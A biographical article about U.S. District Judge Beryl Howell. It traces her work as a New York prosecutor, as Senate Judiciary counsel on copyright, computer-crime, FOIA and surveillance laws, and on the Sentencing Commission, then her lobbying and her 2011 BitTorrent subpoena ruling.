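# Beryl Howell: Career from Senate Counsel to Chief Judge of the Federal Trial Court in Washington

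## Education and criminal law work as a prosecutor and sentencing commissioner

Beryl A. Howell (born 1956) is a United States district judge in Washington, D.C. She prosecuted drug and corruption cases in New York, spent ten years as a lawyer for the Senate, helped run a digital forensics company, and sat on the commission that writes the federal sentencing guidelines, which recommend ranges of punishment for federal crimes. President Barack Obama appointed her to the bench at the end of 2010. From 2016 to 2023 she was chief judge, administering the court while still deciding cases. In August 2023 she ruled that copyright does not cover a work that an AI made without a human author.

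The dates below come from two official biographies, the Federal Judicial Center's *Howell, Beryl Alaine* and the Congressional Directory entry in govinfo's *United States District Court for the District of Columbia*.

| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Law clerk to Judge Dickinson Debevoise, federal trial court in New Jersey |
| 1985–87 | Litigation associate, Schulte Roth & Zabel, New York |
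| 1987–93 | Assistant U.S. attorney, Eastern District of New York; deputy chief of narcotics from 1990 |
| 1993–2003 | Counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee staff; general counsel from 1997 |
| 2003–09 | Executive managing director and general counsel, Stroz Friedberg |
| 2004–13 | Member, U.S. Sentencing Commission (the Directory gives 2011 as the end) |
| 2010– | Judge, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia; chief judge 2016–23; senior status, a form of semi-retirement, since February 2024 |

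### Federal courts, prosecutors and grand juries

A federal case normally starts in a district court, or trial court. One judge presides, and in a criminal trial a jury usually decides guilt. The losing side can go to a federal appeals court, where a panel of usually three judges checks whether the trial judge got the law right. The appeals judges do not hear witnesses. The D.C. Circuit reviews the decisions of Howell's court, and the Second Circuit reviews those of the federal trial courts in New York, where she was a prosecutor.

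The president appoints a U.S. attorney for each district, and assistant U.S. attorneys do most of the daily work. They direct investigations with agencies such as the FBI, choose which charges to seek, negotiate guilty pleas and try the cases that do not settle. They generally need a grand jury to charge a serious crime. A grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens that meets in secret and can demand documents and testimony. The prosecutor presents the evidence with no judge or defense lawyer in the room. If at least 12 jurors find probable cause, they return an indictment, and the case moves into open court.

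### Education and first jobs

In 1978, Howell earned a philosophy degree with honors from Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania, where she was president of the Honor Board. In 1983, she graduated from Columbia Law School, where she was named a Harlan Fiske Stone Scholar, an academic distinction, and was notes editor of a journal of transnational law.

Her first job out of law school was clerking for Debevoise, in the same kind of court she later joined. Law clerks research the legal questions in a judge's cases and help draft the opinions. She then spent two years as a litigator at Schulte Roth & Zabel before moving in 1987 to the U.S. attorney's office for the Eastern District of New York, which covers Brooklyn, Queens, Staten Island and Long Island.

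### The New York prosecutions

The fullest account of Howell's cases comes from Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, who supported her confirmation, had employed her for a decade, and chaired the committee considering her judgeship. Leahy (2010) said in *Statement Of Senator Patrick Leahy On The Nomination Of Beryl Howell* that descriptions of her cases "read like crime novels," and he summarized four of them in a paragraph. Some of his account can be checked against other records.

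The heroin case has the best outside documentation. Leahy credited Howell with prosecuting the leaders of the Flying Dragons, a gang in Manhattan's Chinatown, and with extraditing its head, who had fled to Hong Kong. Leahy did not name him, but the description fits Johnny Eng, whom the South China Morning Post's *Rise and fall of Machine Gun Johnny* called the gang's "one-time boss of bosses".

The Second Circuit's opinion on Eng's appeal, *U.S. v. Eng* (1994), describes how the heroin was smuggled. In early 1987 Eng paid an associate, Wah Tom Lee, $50,000 for each of six shipments, totaling 66 kilograms, that she collected from couriers flying into Kennedy Airport. He also had parcels mailed from Hong Kong to people in New York who agreed to receive them for $20,000 apiece. The first parcel held stuffed animals, peppers and tea boxes, with seven kilograms of heroin in the tea. According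 to the government, another 78 kilograms were hidden inside a machine for washing bean sprouts.

The scheme collapsed after customs officers in California found heroin in three more boxes in February 1988. Drug agents let one box be delivered and arrested the woman who accepted it. She cooperated, which led to a second arrest and a second cooperator, and by early March agents had arrested Lee and two others. Eng was in custody in Hong Kong from August 1989 until his extradition on November 1, 1991.

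After a four-week trial, the jury convicted him over the couriers and the parcels and acquitted him over the washing machine. Judge Reena Raggi sentenced him to 292 months, a little over 24 years. The case was more complicated than Leahy's summary suggests. In an earlier trial of Eng's associates, prosecutors had argued that the first two parcels went to a different buyer, and Eng's name never came up. They later gave a key witness a polygraph test, revised their view of her truthfulness, and agreed to have that buyer's conviction vacated. Eng argued that his jury should have heard that prosecutors had changed their account. The Second Circuit disagreed and affirmed the judgment.

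The opinion does not list Howell among the prosecutors for the appeal. Her absence is weak evidence about her role at trial, since she left for the Senate in 1993 and the court heard the appeal that October, but it means the account of her personal role in the case depends on Leahy's word. Eng's conviction did not end the gang. The separate U.S. attorney's office in Manhattan later indicted the Flying Dragons, and the South China Morning Post's *Last major Chinatown gang broken* reported the indictment as the end of the last big Chinatown gang.

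Leahy gave no names or dates for the Colombian case. He said Howell prosecuted a group of drug dealers whom agents arrested as they packed almost $20 million in cash into a hidden compartment of a truck to send it out of the country. Some of the defendants then tried to bribe officials to get them out of prison, and she prosecuted the people behind that plan too.

At her 2010 confirmation hearing, Howell told Senator Al Franken that she had convicted about 20 building inspectors across several New York boroughs (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Confirmation Hearings on Federal Appointments*, 2011). Leahy put the number at "over 20". Owners could not use a new building without a certificate of occupancy, and the inspectors withheld it until the owner paid them. Howell said they went to jail for about three years. According to the Directory entry on govinfo, the FBI and New York City's Department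 of Investigation both gave her awards in 1992 for a public corruption investigation and prosecution, which may have been this case.

### The Sentencing Commission

Howell became a prosecutor in the year the sentencing guidelines took effect. Congress had created the Sentencing Commission in 1984 because judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The guidelines use a grid that gives the judge a range in months, based on the seriousness of the offense, on a scale of 43 levels, and the defendant's criminal record, in six categories.

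Sentences in drug cases depend heavily on the weight of the drugs, which can include more than the jury found. Raggi counted the 78 kilograms from the washing machine when she sentenced Eng, although the jury had acquitted him of the charges involving those drugs.

President George W. Bush nominated Howell to the Sentencing Commission in 2004, while she was at Stroz Friedberg. At her hearing that September, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Confirmation Hearings on Federal Appointments* (2007), she said that she had spent her first years as a prosecutor learning to use the sentencing guidelines and had developed "enormous respect" for them, though they were "not perfect". She offered the Commission her ability to explain its proposals to Congress. Senator Mike DeWine pointed out that many judges disliked the idea of a sentencing commission and asked how it took their views into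 account. Howell said that she was still learning that side of the job.

The job changed almost at once, in January 2005, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines no longer bound judges. Judges must still calculate and consider the guideline range, but they may sentence outside it.

Making or changing a guideline takes most of a year. The Commission studies sentencing data, publishes a proposal, and takes written comments and testimony from judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and the public. At least four of its seven voting members must vote for the final text. The Commission sends the text to Congress by May 1, and it takes effect on November 1 unless Congress passes a law to stop it.

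### Crack cocaine

The best-known change of Howell's years on the Commission concerned sentences for crack cocaine. Under a 1986 law, selling 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine carried a mandatory minimum of five years in prison, and selling 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder carried a minimum of ten. Only Congress could change those minimums, but the Commission could change the sentencing guidelines based on them, which were harsher than the law required. The guideline range for 5 grams of crack began at 63 months, three months above the minimum.

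In April 2007 the Commission voted to lower the crack guidelines by two levels. Congress let the change stand, and it took effect that November. The table gives the range in months for a seller with little or no criminal record and no other adjustments.

| Amount of crack | Before November 2007 | After the 2007 change | After the 2010 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 grams | 63–78 | 51–63 | 21–27 |
| 50 grams | 121–151 | 97–121 | 63–78 |

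The middle column makes the 2007 change look larger than it was. The five-year minimum still applied to 5 grams, so a judge bound by it could not go below 60 months, and the actual range was 60 to 63 months. For 50 grams, it was 120 to 121 months. The reduction helped people more if their drug weights put them well above a mandatory minimum.

The Commission then had to decide whether people already in prison should benefit. Its policy is to weigh the purpose of a change, its size, and how hard it would be for courts to apply to old cases. The difficulty for courts was a serious concern because the Commission's staff estimated that some 19,500 prisoners could qualify, with an average cut of a little over two years. The Justice Department opposed the idea, citing the burden on courts and the danger of releasing violent offenders early. The argument in favor was that two people with the same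 crime and the same record should not serve different terms because judges sentenced them on different dates.

On December 11, 2007, the Commission, including Howell, voted unanimously for retroactivity. From March 2008, prisoners could ask a judge for a shorter sentence, and the judge could refuse, for instance to protect public safety.

The larger change, to the mandatory minimums, required an act of Congress. Leahy said that Howell contributed to the Commission report that led to the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010. He did not name the report, but of the four on cocaine that the Commission had sent Congress by then, only the one from May 2007 was issued during her term. In it, the Commission told Congress that the 100-to-1 ratio between powder and crack overstated the relative harm of crack and fell mostly on Black defendants, and it urged higher thresholds for the mandatory minimums. "Led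 to" overstates the report's role, since the Commission had been criticizing the ratio since 1995, but the act did much of what the Commission recommended. It raised the five-year threshold for crack from 5 to 28 grams and the ten-year threshold from 50 to 280, which reduced the ratio to about 18 to 1.

The House passed the bill on July 28, 2010, the day of Howell's judicial confirmation hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Senator Jeff Sessions, the senior Republican, announced the news at the hearing, and Leahy said that Howell had dealt with the disparity on the Commission.

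Sources disagree on when Howell left the Sentencing Commission. The Directory entry on govinfo gives 2011, the year she took her oath as a judge, and the Federal Judicial Center gives 2013. The later date is more likely, because judges may sit on the Commission and Howell would not have had to leave when she became one. Ketanji Brown Jackson, for example, became a judge of the same court in March 2013 and remained a commissioner until December 2014. If 2013 is correct, Howell was still a member in June 2011, when the Commission voted unanimously to apply the guideline changes that followed the Fair Sentencing Act to people already in prison.

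### Her answers to Senator Sessions

Sessions had worked on the crack bill, but he also wanted judges to stay close to the guidelines, and after the hearing he sent Howell written questions. He first cited a May 2009 talk in which she had reported that only about 40% of sentences in the Washington trial court fell within the guideline range. He asked whether she agreed that the guidelines, properly followed, help to make sentences predictable and uniform, and whether as a judge she would conclude that they were wrong more than half the time.

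In *Responses of Beryl A. Howell*, Howell answered the first question with one word, "yes." In answer to the second, she said she would first calculate the correct guideline range, then consider whether any of the Commission's policy statements or commentary bore on the case. Finally, she would weigh all the factors in the sentencing statute, including the nature of the crime, the defendant's history, deterrence, public safety and the need to avoid unwarranted differences in the sentences of similar defendants. She would hear both sides and explain her reasons.

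This was an accurate statement of the law after *Booker*, but it did not answer his question. A judge could follow all three steps and sentence within the range almost always or only rarely. The 40% figure was also weaker evidence that judges were defying the guidelines than it appeared, because, as Sessions acknowledged, the government had requested many of the lower sentences. Prosecutors commonly do this for defendants who help them convict someone else.

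## Counsel to Senator Leahy on computer crime, copyright and public records, 1993–2003

In 1993 Leahy hired Howell for the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles bills on crime, the courts, copyright and surveillance. Senators sit on several committees and leave most of the detail to staff lawyers, called counsel. Counsel turn a senator's idea into draft text, meet the agencies, companies and advocacy groups it would affect, and negotiate the wording with other senators' staff in both parties. They also find witnesses for hearings and prepare the senator's questions. The senator's name goes on the result, so it is hard to tell later who wrote what.

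According to the Directory entry on govinfo, Howell was senior counsel on the Subcommittee on Technology and the Law in 1993–94 and on the Subcommittee on Antitrust, Business Rights and Competition in 1995–96, then general counsel from 1997 to 2003.

The party with a Senate majority chairs every committee, and the chairman largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Leahy chaired the technology subcommittee while Democrats held the Senate in 1993 and 1994. Republicans then won the majority, and Orrin Hatch of Utah became chairman of the full committee in 1995. Leahy became its senior Democrat in 1997. He chaired it for 17 days in January 2001 and again from June 2001 to January 2003, after a Republican senator left his party and gave Democrats the majority. The American Law Institute's *The Hon. Beryl A. Howell* describes her as an adviser to "chairman Patrick Leahy", but he chaired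 the full committee for less than two of her ten years there.

From 1995 to mid-2001, nothing Howell drafted could become law without Republican support. This helps to explain why her legislative record mostly concerns hackers, copyright and public records, subjects on which the parties could agree. Staff could still do a good deal on oversight. Leahy credited her with work on the 1995 hearings into Ruby Ridge, the 1992 siege in Idaho in which an FBI sniper killed an unarmed woman, and said the hearings led to improvements at the FBI.

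### The evidence for her role

Howell's name appears in a record from the time for only one law. The Congressional Record's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998) prints the Senate proceedings of October 8, 1998, when the final version of the act passed. Hatch thanked "Beryl Howell, Minority General Counsel," and two Democratic colleagues for "invaluable assistance on all levels." He called his own staff director, Manus Cooney, the "staff pilot" for the bill. Howell clearly worked on it, but Republican staff led the work, and Hatch did not credit her with any specific provision.

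The other credits came years later, most of them in Leahy's 2010 statement supporting her nomination as a judge. Others come from critics of her first file-sharing rulings, who wanted to show that she favored copyright owners. TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Case Judge Is a Former RIAA Lobbyist and Pirate Chaser* credits her with helping to draft three copyright laws. An Ars Technica article, quoted in a reader's comment on Slashdot (2011), adds a wiretapping law. A biography from Sunshine Week, an open-government campaign, covers her work on public records.

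| Law | Year | Who credits Howell |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) | 1994 | Ars Technica, quoted on Slashdot |
| National Information Infrastructure Protection Act | 1996 | Leahy |
| Electronic Freedom of Information Act Amendments | 1996 | Leahy, Sunshine Week |
| No Electronic Theft Act | 1997 | Leahy, TorrentFreak, Ars Technica |
| DMCA | 1998 | Hatch in the Congressional Record, Leahy, TorrentFreak, Ars Technica |
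| Anti-Cybersquatting Consumer Protection Act | 1999 | Leahy |
| Digital Theft Deterrence and Copyright Damages Improvement Act | 1999 | TorrentFreak |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 2001 | American Law Institute |

Both Leahy and Howell's critics had a reason to make her role sound large, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Given her job, though, she probably worked on all of these bills in some way.

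### Computer crime

Leahy also credited Howell with work on "our Computer Fraud and Abuse statute". Congress passed that law in 1986, when she was in private practice, so he must have meant later amendments. The most important of these was the National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1996.

The 1986 law mainly protected government and bank computers. Its ban on taking information covered financial and credit records, so someone who broke into a company's network and copied other files, without damaging anything or committing fraud, might not have violated the law. The 1996 act introduced the term "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. The act made it a crime to obtain any information from such a computer by accessing it without authorization, or by exceeding authorized access, if the conduct involved communication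 across state or national borders. It also covered extortion by threatening to damage a computer.

Under the act, an employee with permission to use a system was liable only for damaging it intentionally. An intruder was also liable for reckless damage and, with a lighter penalty, for accidental damage.

As the internet spread, almost every computer became a protected one, and critics argued that the law could turn breaking a website's rules into a federal crime. Prosecutors used that theory in 2008 against Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a false MySpace profile used to torment a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. The jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors for violating MySpace's terms of service, but the judge threw out the verdict. In 2021 the Supreme Court settled part of the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a Georgia police officer who looked up a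 license plate for money. It held that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed authorized access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Both prosecutions used the information offense that Congress had broadened in 1996.

### Copying without profit

The No Electronic Theft Act was a response to a failed prosecution. In 1993 and 1994 David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an online bulletin board where people could upload and download commercial software for free. Prosecutors estimated the losses at more than $1 million. They could not charge him with criminal copyright infringement because it required a motive of commercial advantage or private financial gain, so they charged him with conspiring to commit wire fraud. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case in December 1994. He disapproved of what LaMacchia had allegedly done, but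 held that prosecutors could not use the fraud law to get around the limits of copyright law, and that it was up to Congress to change those limits.

In the 1997 act, Congress defined financial gain to include receiving other copyrighted works, which covered people who swapped files. It also made willful copying or distribution a crime even without financial gain, if the copies made within 180 days had a total retail value above $1,000. The maximum sentence was one year in prison, or three years for at least ten copies worth $2,500 or more.

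In *Digital Theft Deterrence and Copyright Damages Improvement Act of 1999*, Leahy (1999) described the act as the enacted form of a bill he had introduced in two successive Congresses. The bill that passed was a House bill by Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican. Because Leahy was in the minority, his staff could work on a problem for years and see the solution pass as another member's bill.

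The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, asked President Bill Clinton to veto the bill. It feared that scientists could become criminals by posting their own papers online, since journals often owned the copyright. Clinton signed the bill in December 1997.

### The DMCA

The DMCA began as a bill to carry out two international copyright treaties and grew into a settlement between copyright owners and technology companies. In *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, Leahy (1998) listed the participants in the negotiations, including libraries, universities, telephone companies, internet providers, broadcasters and device manufacturers. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

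Internet providers wanted protection from lawsuits over what their customers did. The law gave them a safe harbor from liability, with conditions that depend on the service. A company that only carries traffic has the fewest duties. One that hosts customers' files must promptly remove infringing material when it learns of the material or receives a proper notice from a copyright owner. All providers must have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

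An amendment by Leahy, Hatch and Senator John Ashcroft protected users against mistaken complaints. A user whose material has been taken down can send a counter-notice, and the host must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. If Howell drafted any part of the liability rules, this amendment is a likely candidate, because she worked for Leahy. Critics have long complained that the system still favors removal. A host risks little by taking down lawful material but can lose its protection from liability by leaving infringing material up.

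The DMCA also gave copyright owners a quick way to identify users. An owner can ask the clerk of any district court for a subpoena, a legal order that in this case requires an internet provider to name a customer. The owner supplies a copy of the infringement notice and a sworn statement that the name will be used only to protect copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. The owner does not have to file a lawsuit first, and no judge reviews the evidence.

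This worked for websites, where the host holds the disputed file, but not for file-sharing networks, where the file sits on the user's computer and the provider only carries the traffic. In December 2003 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Verizon, which had refused to identify customers to the record companies' trade association. The court reasoned that the subpoena depends on a notice identifying material the provider can remove, and Verizon had nothing to remove. Another appeals court ruled the same way for Charter, a cable company, in 2005.

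The two decisions rested on the wording of the statute, though Boing Boing's *RIAA Lobbyist-Turned-Judge* (2012) presents them as a recognition of "basic privacy rights". In practice, they made record companies sue unnamed users before the companies could find out who those users were. As a judge, Howell later cited the dissent in the Charter case with approval.

The most disputed part of the law was its ban on breaking digital locks, the encryption and other technology that controls access to a work. The ban also covers supplying tools to break them. Copyright law normally allows some unlicensed copying, known as fair use, for purposes such as criticism and teaching, but breaking a lock to make such a copy can still violate the ban. Ashcroft said during the final Senate debate that the original version could have led to a "pay-per-use" society. According to the Congressional Record, he accepted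 a compromise that lets the Librarian of Congress exempt classes of works when the ban harms lawful uses. The Librarian now reviews the exemptions every three years.

The law also made exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but they did not end the conflict. In 2001 Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music-protection technology after the recording industry warned that he could be sued for presenting it. He presented it a few months later, after the industry backed down.

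Libraries got more of what they wanted. Leahy listed among their gains the right to make up to three preservation copies of a work, including digital ones, and to move works to a new format when the equipment for reading the old one is no longer sold. He had proposed the three-copy rule in an earlier bill.

### Higher damages and domain names

A copyright owner who wins a lawsuit can choose statutory damages, which the court sets within a legal range, without proving actual loss. In 1999 Congress raised the range for the first time since 1988. The figures, which Leahy gave on the Senate floor, apply to each work infringed.

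| Statutory damages per work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | $500 | $750 |
| Ordinary maximum | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $100,000 | $150,000 |

Courts could still award as little as $200 for innocent infringement. The Senate had first passed a version that added a tier of $250,000 per work for a willful and repeated pattern of infringement. The original House bill would have punished repeat infringers more heavily even if they were only negligent, and Leahy had objected that this could discourage fair use. The final law dropped the heavier penalties for repeat infringement.

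The damages apply to each work, so they fell heavily on people who shared music. For 24 songs, the new minimum was $18,000 and the maximum for willful infringement was $3.6 million. In 2009 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who had made no money from sharing 24 songs, to pay $1.92 million. After further proceedings she owed $222,000. Critics considered such awards out of proportion to the harm, while the record companies argued that high damages were necessary to deter copying that was hard to detect.

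Leahy also opposed a House plan to tell the Sentencing Commission exactly how to punish copyright crimes. The plan would have based sentences on the retail price of the legitimate product, which he thought would treat very different offenses alike. The Commission had not yet carried out the instructions in the 1997 act because it had no members from October 1998 until November 1999. Howell joined the Commission five years later.

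The Anti-Cybersquatting Consumer Protection Act, also from 1999, dealt with people who registered companies' names as web addresses to sell to those companies. It let trademark owners sue anyone who registered such an address with a bad-faith intent to profit, and collect between $1,000 and $100,000 per address. If they could not find the registrant, they could sue to take over the address. Free-speech advocates worried that companies would use the law against websites that criticized them.

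### Public records

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to exemptions for matters such as national security and personal privacy. Congress wrote the law with paper records in mind. In 1984, a judge on the federal trial court in Washington, which Howell later joined, ruled that the Interior Department could give microfiche to a requester who had asked for computer tape.

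The 1996 amendments reversed that rule. They clarified that the law covers electronic records and required agencies to supply records in the format a requester asks for if they can readily do so. Agencies also had to make reasonable efforts to search their databases and to put certain new records online, including those they expected many people to request. Congress doubled the deadline for answering a request from 10 to 20 working days, hoping that agencies would meet a more realistic limit, and created a faster track for urgent requests.

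Many agencies missed the new deadline too, and the online requirement was weakly enforced. In 2007 the National Security Archive, a research group that uses the law heavily, found that only about one agency in five had posted everything the amendments required.

Howell's awards are good evidence that she contributed substantially to this work, because they came from people who used the law, and congressional staff are rarely well known enough outside Congress to receive them. The National Freedom of Information Act Hall of Fame inducted her in 2001. Its first class, in 1996, had included Leahy and Senator Hank Brown, the Colorado Republican who worked with him on the amendments. In 2004 the Society of Professional Journalists gave her its First Amendment Award for "the important work she has done on behalf of all journalists", as quoted by Sunshine Week.

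### Wiretaps and the USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed CALEA in 1994, during Howell's first two years on the staff, when Leahy chaired the technology subcommittee and sponsored the Senate bill. The FBI feared that digital telephone networks and features such as call forwarding would prevent it from carrying out court-approved wiretaps. The act required telephone companies to build their networks so that they could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to investigators. It authorized $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment.

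CALEA, as Congress passed it, exempted "information services" such as email, so Ars Technica was wrong to describe it as extending wiretap powers to the internet. The Federal Communications Commission applied the act to broadband providers in 2005, after Howell had left. The act also strengthened some privacy protections. For example, it required investigators to show a court specific facts before obtaining detailed records of a person's email use.

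Privacy groups objected, with good reason, that a network designed for wiretapping would also be easier for others to tap. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese government hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance.

The USA PATRIOT Act, the government's main legislative response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, was the only law in the table of Howell's credits that passed while Leahy chaired the full committee. Congress also had less time to deliberate on it than on any other law in the table. Howell described the negotiations in "Seven Weeks: The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act", published in the George Washington Law Review in 2004. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) used her article as one of only two substantial accounts of how the law passed.

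On September 13 the Senate approved a first set of antiterrorism measures after about 30 minutes of debate, although Leahy asked for more time to study them. As Wong summarizes Howell's article, Attorney General John Ashcroft, a former senator, repeatedly demanded that Congress pass the administration's proposals without debate or changes, and threatened it with political blame if another attack occurred. When the Senate bill reached the floor on October 11, leaders of both parties wanted no changes to the compromise. Only Senator Russ Feingold of Wisconsin offered amendments, and all three failed. The two chambers then skipped the formal conference that normally reconciles their bills, because the administration feared what the conference members might do. President George W. Bush signed the act on October 26.

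Howell was an insider, so her account is valuable but also partial. Leahy had negotiated the Senate bill and voted for the final act, so her emphasis on the administration's pressure also helped to explain his vote. Viet Dinh, a senior Justice Department official at the time, maintained that the administration had listened to a range of concerned groups. Others supported her on the speed of the process, including a New York Law School professor who wrote in History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005) that most House Democrats did not receive the bill until shortly before they voted.

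The act made it easier for intelligence agents and criminal investigators to share information. It allowed a secret court to order businesses to hand over "any tangible things" for terrorism and espionage investigations, and it let investigators search a home and notify the occupant later. Because of doubts about these powers, Congress set several of them, including the one for business records, to expire at the end of 2005.

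The ACLU, a civil-liberties organization, wanted the renewed law to require facts connecting the records to a suspect and, in most cases, notice of a secret search within seven days. The Senate's bill came close to this. Bush signed the final version in March 2006. It allowed 30 days for notice and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*, made 14 provisions permanent. The business-records power remained temporary. Since October 2001 the government had been collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk on the president's authority, without court orders. In May 2006 the secret court allowed the collection to continue under the business-records power. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute did not permit this, and Congress ended the program that year.

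Howell criticized how the act was passed but defended the law itself in the Pennsylvania Bar Association Quarterly in January 2005. In 2007 she published "FISA's Fruits in Criminal Cases: An Opportunity for Improved Accountability", about the use of evidence from foreign-intelligence surveillance in criminal trials. The act had made this evidence easier for prosecutors to obtain.

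## Recording-industry lobbying, appointment as a judge and copyright rulings

Howell left the Senate in 2003 to help open the Washington office of Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics company in New York. Edward Stroz, a former FBI agent, had founded the company in 2000. His partner, Eric Friedberg, had been a prosecutor in the same U.S. attorney's office as Howell.

Digital forensics is the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers. An examiner usually makes an exact copy of a drive, to keep the original unchanged, and searches the copy for deleted files, signs of an intrusion, or records of who opened a document and when. Companies pay for this work after a break-in, during a lawsuit, or when they suspect an employee of taking secrets. At Howell's confirmation hearing, Leahy told the Senate Judiciary Committee that she had won an FBI Director's Award for helping the government investigate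 an online extortion case. She also taught legal ethics at American University.

### The lobbying

Stroz Friedberg also lobbied Congress, and Howell was one of its lobbyists. An editorial in The Washington Times (2011) named her clients as Universal Music Group and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade association. The American Law Institute lists "recording industry lobbyist" among her former jobs.

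Accounts differ on how much Howell earned from lobbying. TorrentFreak's *RIAA Lobbyist Turned Judge Backpedals On BitTorrent Cases* reported that she "earned close to half a million dollars." The Washington Times put her earnings at several hundred thousand dollars between 2004 and 2008. A reader commenting on Techdirt's *Judge Backpedals On Allowing Mass Infringement Lawsuits* (2011) put the amount from the RIAA at $415,000 for 2005 to 2008.

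All three treated the money as Howell's, which is almost certainly a mistake. In federal lobbying disclosures, a firm reports what each client paid it, not what its individual lobbyists earned. Her share could have been much smaller.

The Washington Times also accused her of lobbying for the laws that made mass file-sharing lawsuits possible. The dates do not support this, because Congress had passed the main laws, including the one that set maximum damages of $150,000 per work, by 1999, when she still worked for Leahy. It is more relevant that her lobbying overlapped with the record companies' lawsuits. Between 2003 and 2008, the companies pursued about 35,000 people for sharing music, often by the method that later came before her as a judge.

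### Nomination and confirmation

Obama nominated Howell on July 14, 2010, to the seat that Judge Paul Friedman had vacated. The hearing on July 28 covered three nominees in 50 minutes. Washington, D.C., has no senators, so its House delegate, Eleanor Holmes Norton, joined Leahy in introducing her.

Leahy described Stroz Friedberg as a forensics firm and did not mention its music clients. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, no senator asked about them. Franken asked another nominee, Kathleen O'Malley, how she would weigh the free flow of information against preventing piracy, but he asked Howell about building inspectors. Howell agreed to a request from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who was presiding, that she promise to follow precedent, prejudge nothing and decide only the question before her.

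The Senate confirmed Howell on December 22, 2010, and she received her commission, the document that formally appoints a judge, on December 27, according to the Federal Judicial Center. She took the oath, which a judge must do before hearing cases, on January 21, 2011. Some sources therefore give 2010 as her start and others 2011.

### The file-sharing decision of March 2011

Her first widely reported decision concerned BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files. A user downloads pieces of a film from many other users while passing pieces on to others. Anyone sharing the film can see the others' IP addresses, the numbers that internet providers assign to their customers' connections. Only the provider can match an address to a customer's name, and the customer may not be the person who downloaded the film.

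Three film companies had hired an anti-piracy firm, Guardaley, to collect the IP addresses of people sharing their films. In 2010 they filed John Doe suits (against people not yet identified), and three other judges let them subpoena internet providers for the names. Time Warner Cable asked the court to cancel its subpoenas, and the cases passed to Howell. The figures come from her March 22 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Call of the Wild Movie, LLC v. Does 1-1,062*.

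| Company suing | Films | Users sued | Time Warner addresses | Howell's decision on the subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call of the Wild Movie | 1 | 1,062 | 224 | Upheld |
| Maverick Entertainment | 13 | 4,350 | 783 | Canceled, with leave to serve it again |
| Donkeyball Movie | 1 | 171 | 21 | Upheld |

Her decision covered only the 1,028 Time Warner addresses and immediately required names for 245 of them, though The Washington Times reported that she had ordered providers to identify all 5,583 users. She canceled the Maverick subpoena because the company had sent it by fax and email instead of delivering it in person. The decision mattered more for its reasoning, which allowed all three suits to continue.

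Four advocacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), filed a brief supporting Time Warner. They first objected to joinder, which means combining many defendants in one suit. Federal rules allow it if the claims arise from the same transaction or series of transactions and share a question of law or fact. The groups argued that these users had done similar things separately. Howell replied that each user was a possible source of the film for the others, and that this connected them enough at such an early stage. Defendants could ask for separate cases once the companies had named them.

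She also relied on the cost of separate suits, which would have required 5,583 filing fees, or about $1.95 million at the $350 then charged, instead of $1,050. She thought joinder helped the users too, because they could see one another's defenses and would not face several suits over several addresses.

The groups' second objection concerned jurisdiction, the court's power over a particular defendant. They argued that most of the users probably lived far from Washington and that free online tools could estimate where an address was. Howell considered the question premature. She wrote that the tools showed only a likely location and that the court could not judge a person's ties to Washington without knowing who the person was.

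On the right to anonymous speech, she accepted that choosing and sharing films involves some expression, but considered the free-speech interest very small when the users' aim was to get films for free. She weighed it against five factors, all of which she found favored the companies: the strength of their claims, how specific their request was, whether they had another way to get the names, how much they needed them, and how much privacy the users could expect.

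Time Warner had said it could look up only 28 addresses a month, so the lookups would have taken about three years. Another judge on the same court, Rosemary Collyer, had accepted that limit in similar cases. Howell rejected it, noting that other providers managed between 113 and 295 a month and that the film companies would pay the costs.

Several judges had already ruled as she did on joinder, and she cited decisions by two colleagues on her court. Other judges refused to allow joinder. In July 2011 a federal court in California let a film company identify one user but not the other 100, because they had been improperly joined, according to K&L Gates' *Pac. Century Int. Ltd. v. Does 1-101* (2011). Judges who took this view commonly reasoned that people who download the same film weeks apart may never exchange any data, and that their defenses differ. For example, one might have an unsecured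 wireless network, and another a roommate who downloaded the film.

The main weakness of Howell's approach was that cases often never reached the later stage at which users could object. According to The Washington Times, companies typically sent each person they identified a letter warning of damages of up to $150,000 per film and offering to settle for $1,500 to $3,900. Even an innocent person could save money by paying, since a lawyer could easily cost more. The companies could therefore profit from the names without having to defend joinder or jurisdiction.

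In April, Howell issued two orders that put some limits on the suits. She told Maverick to dismiss the users it had identified by February 1 but did not intend to sue by name. She told Call of the Wild to explain why she should not dismiss users it had not served with legal papers within the 120 days the rules allowed. Both companies could still add new defendants.

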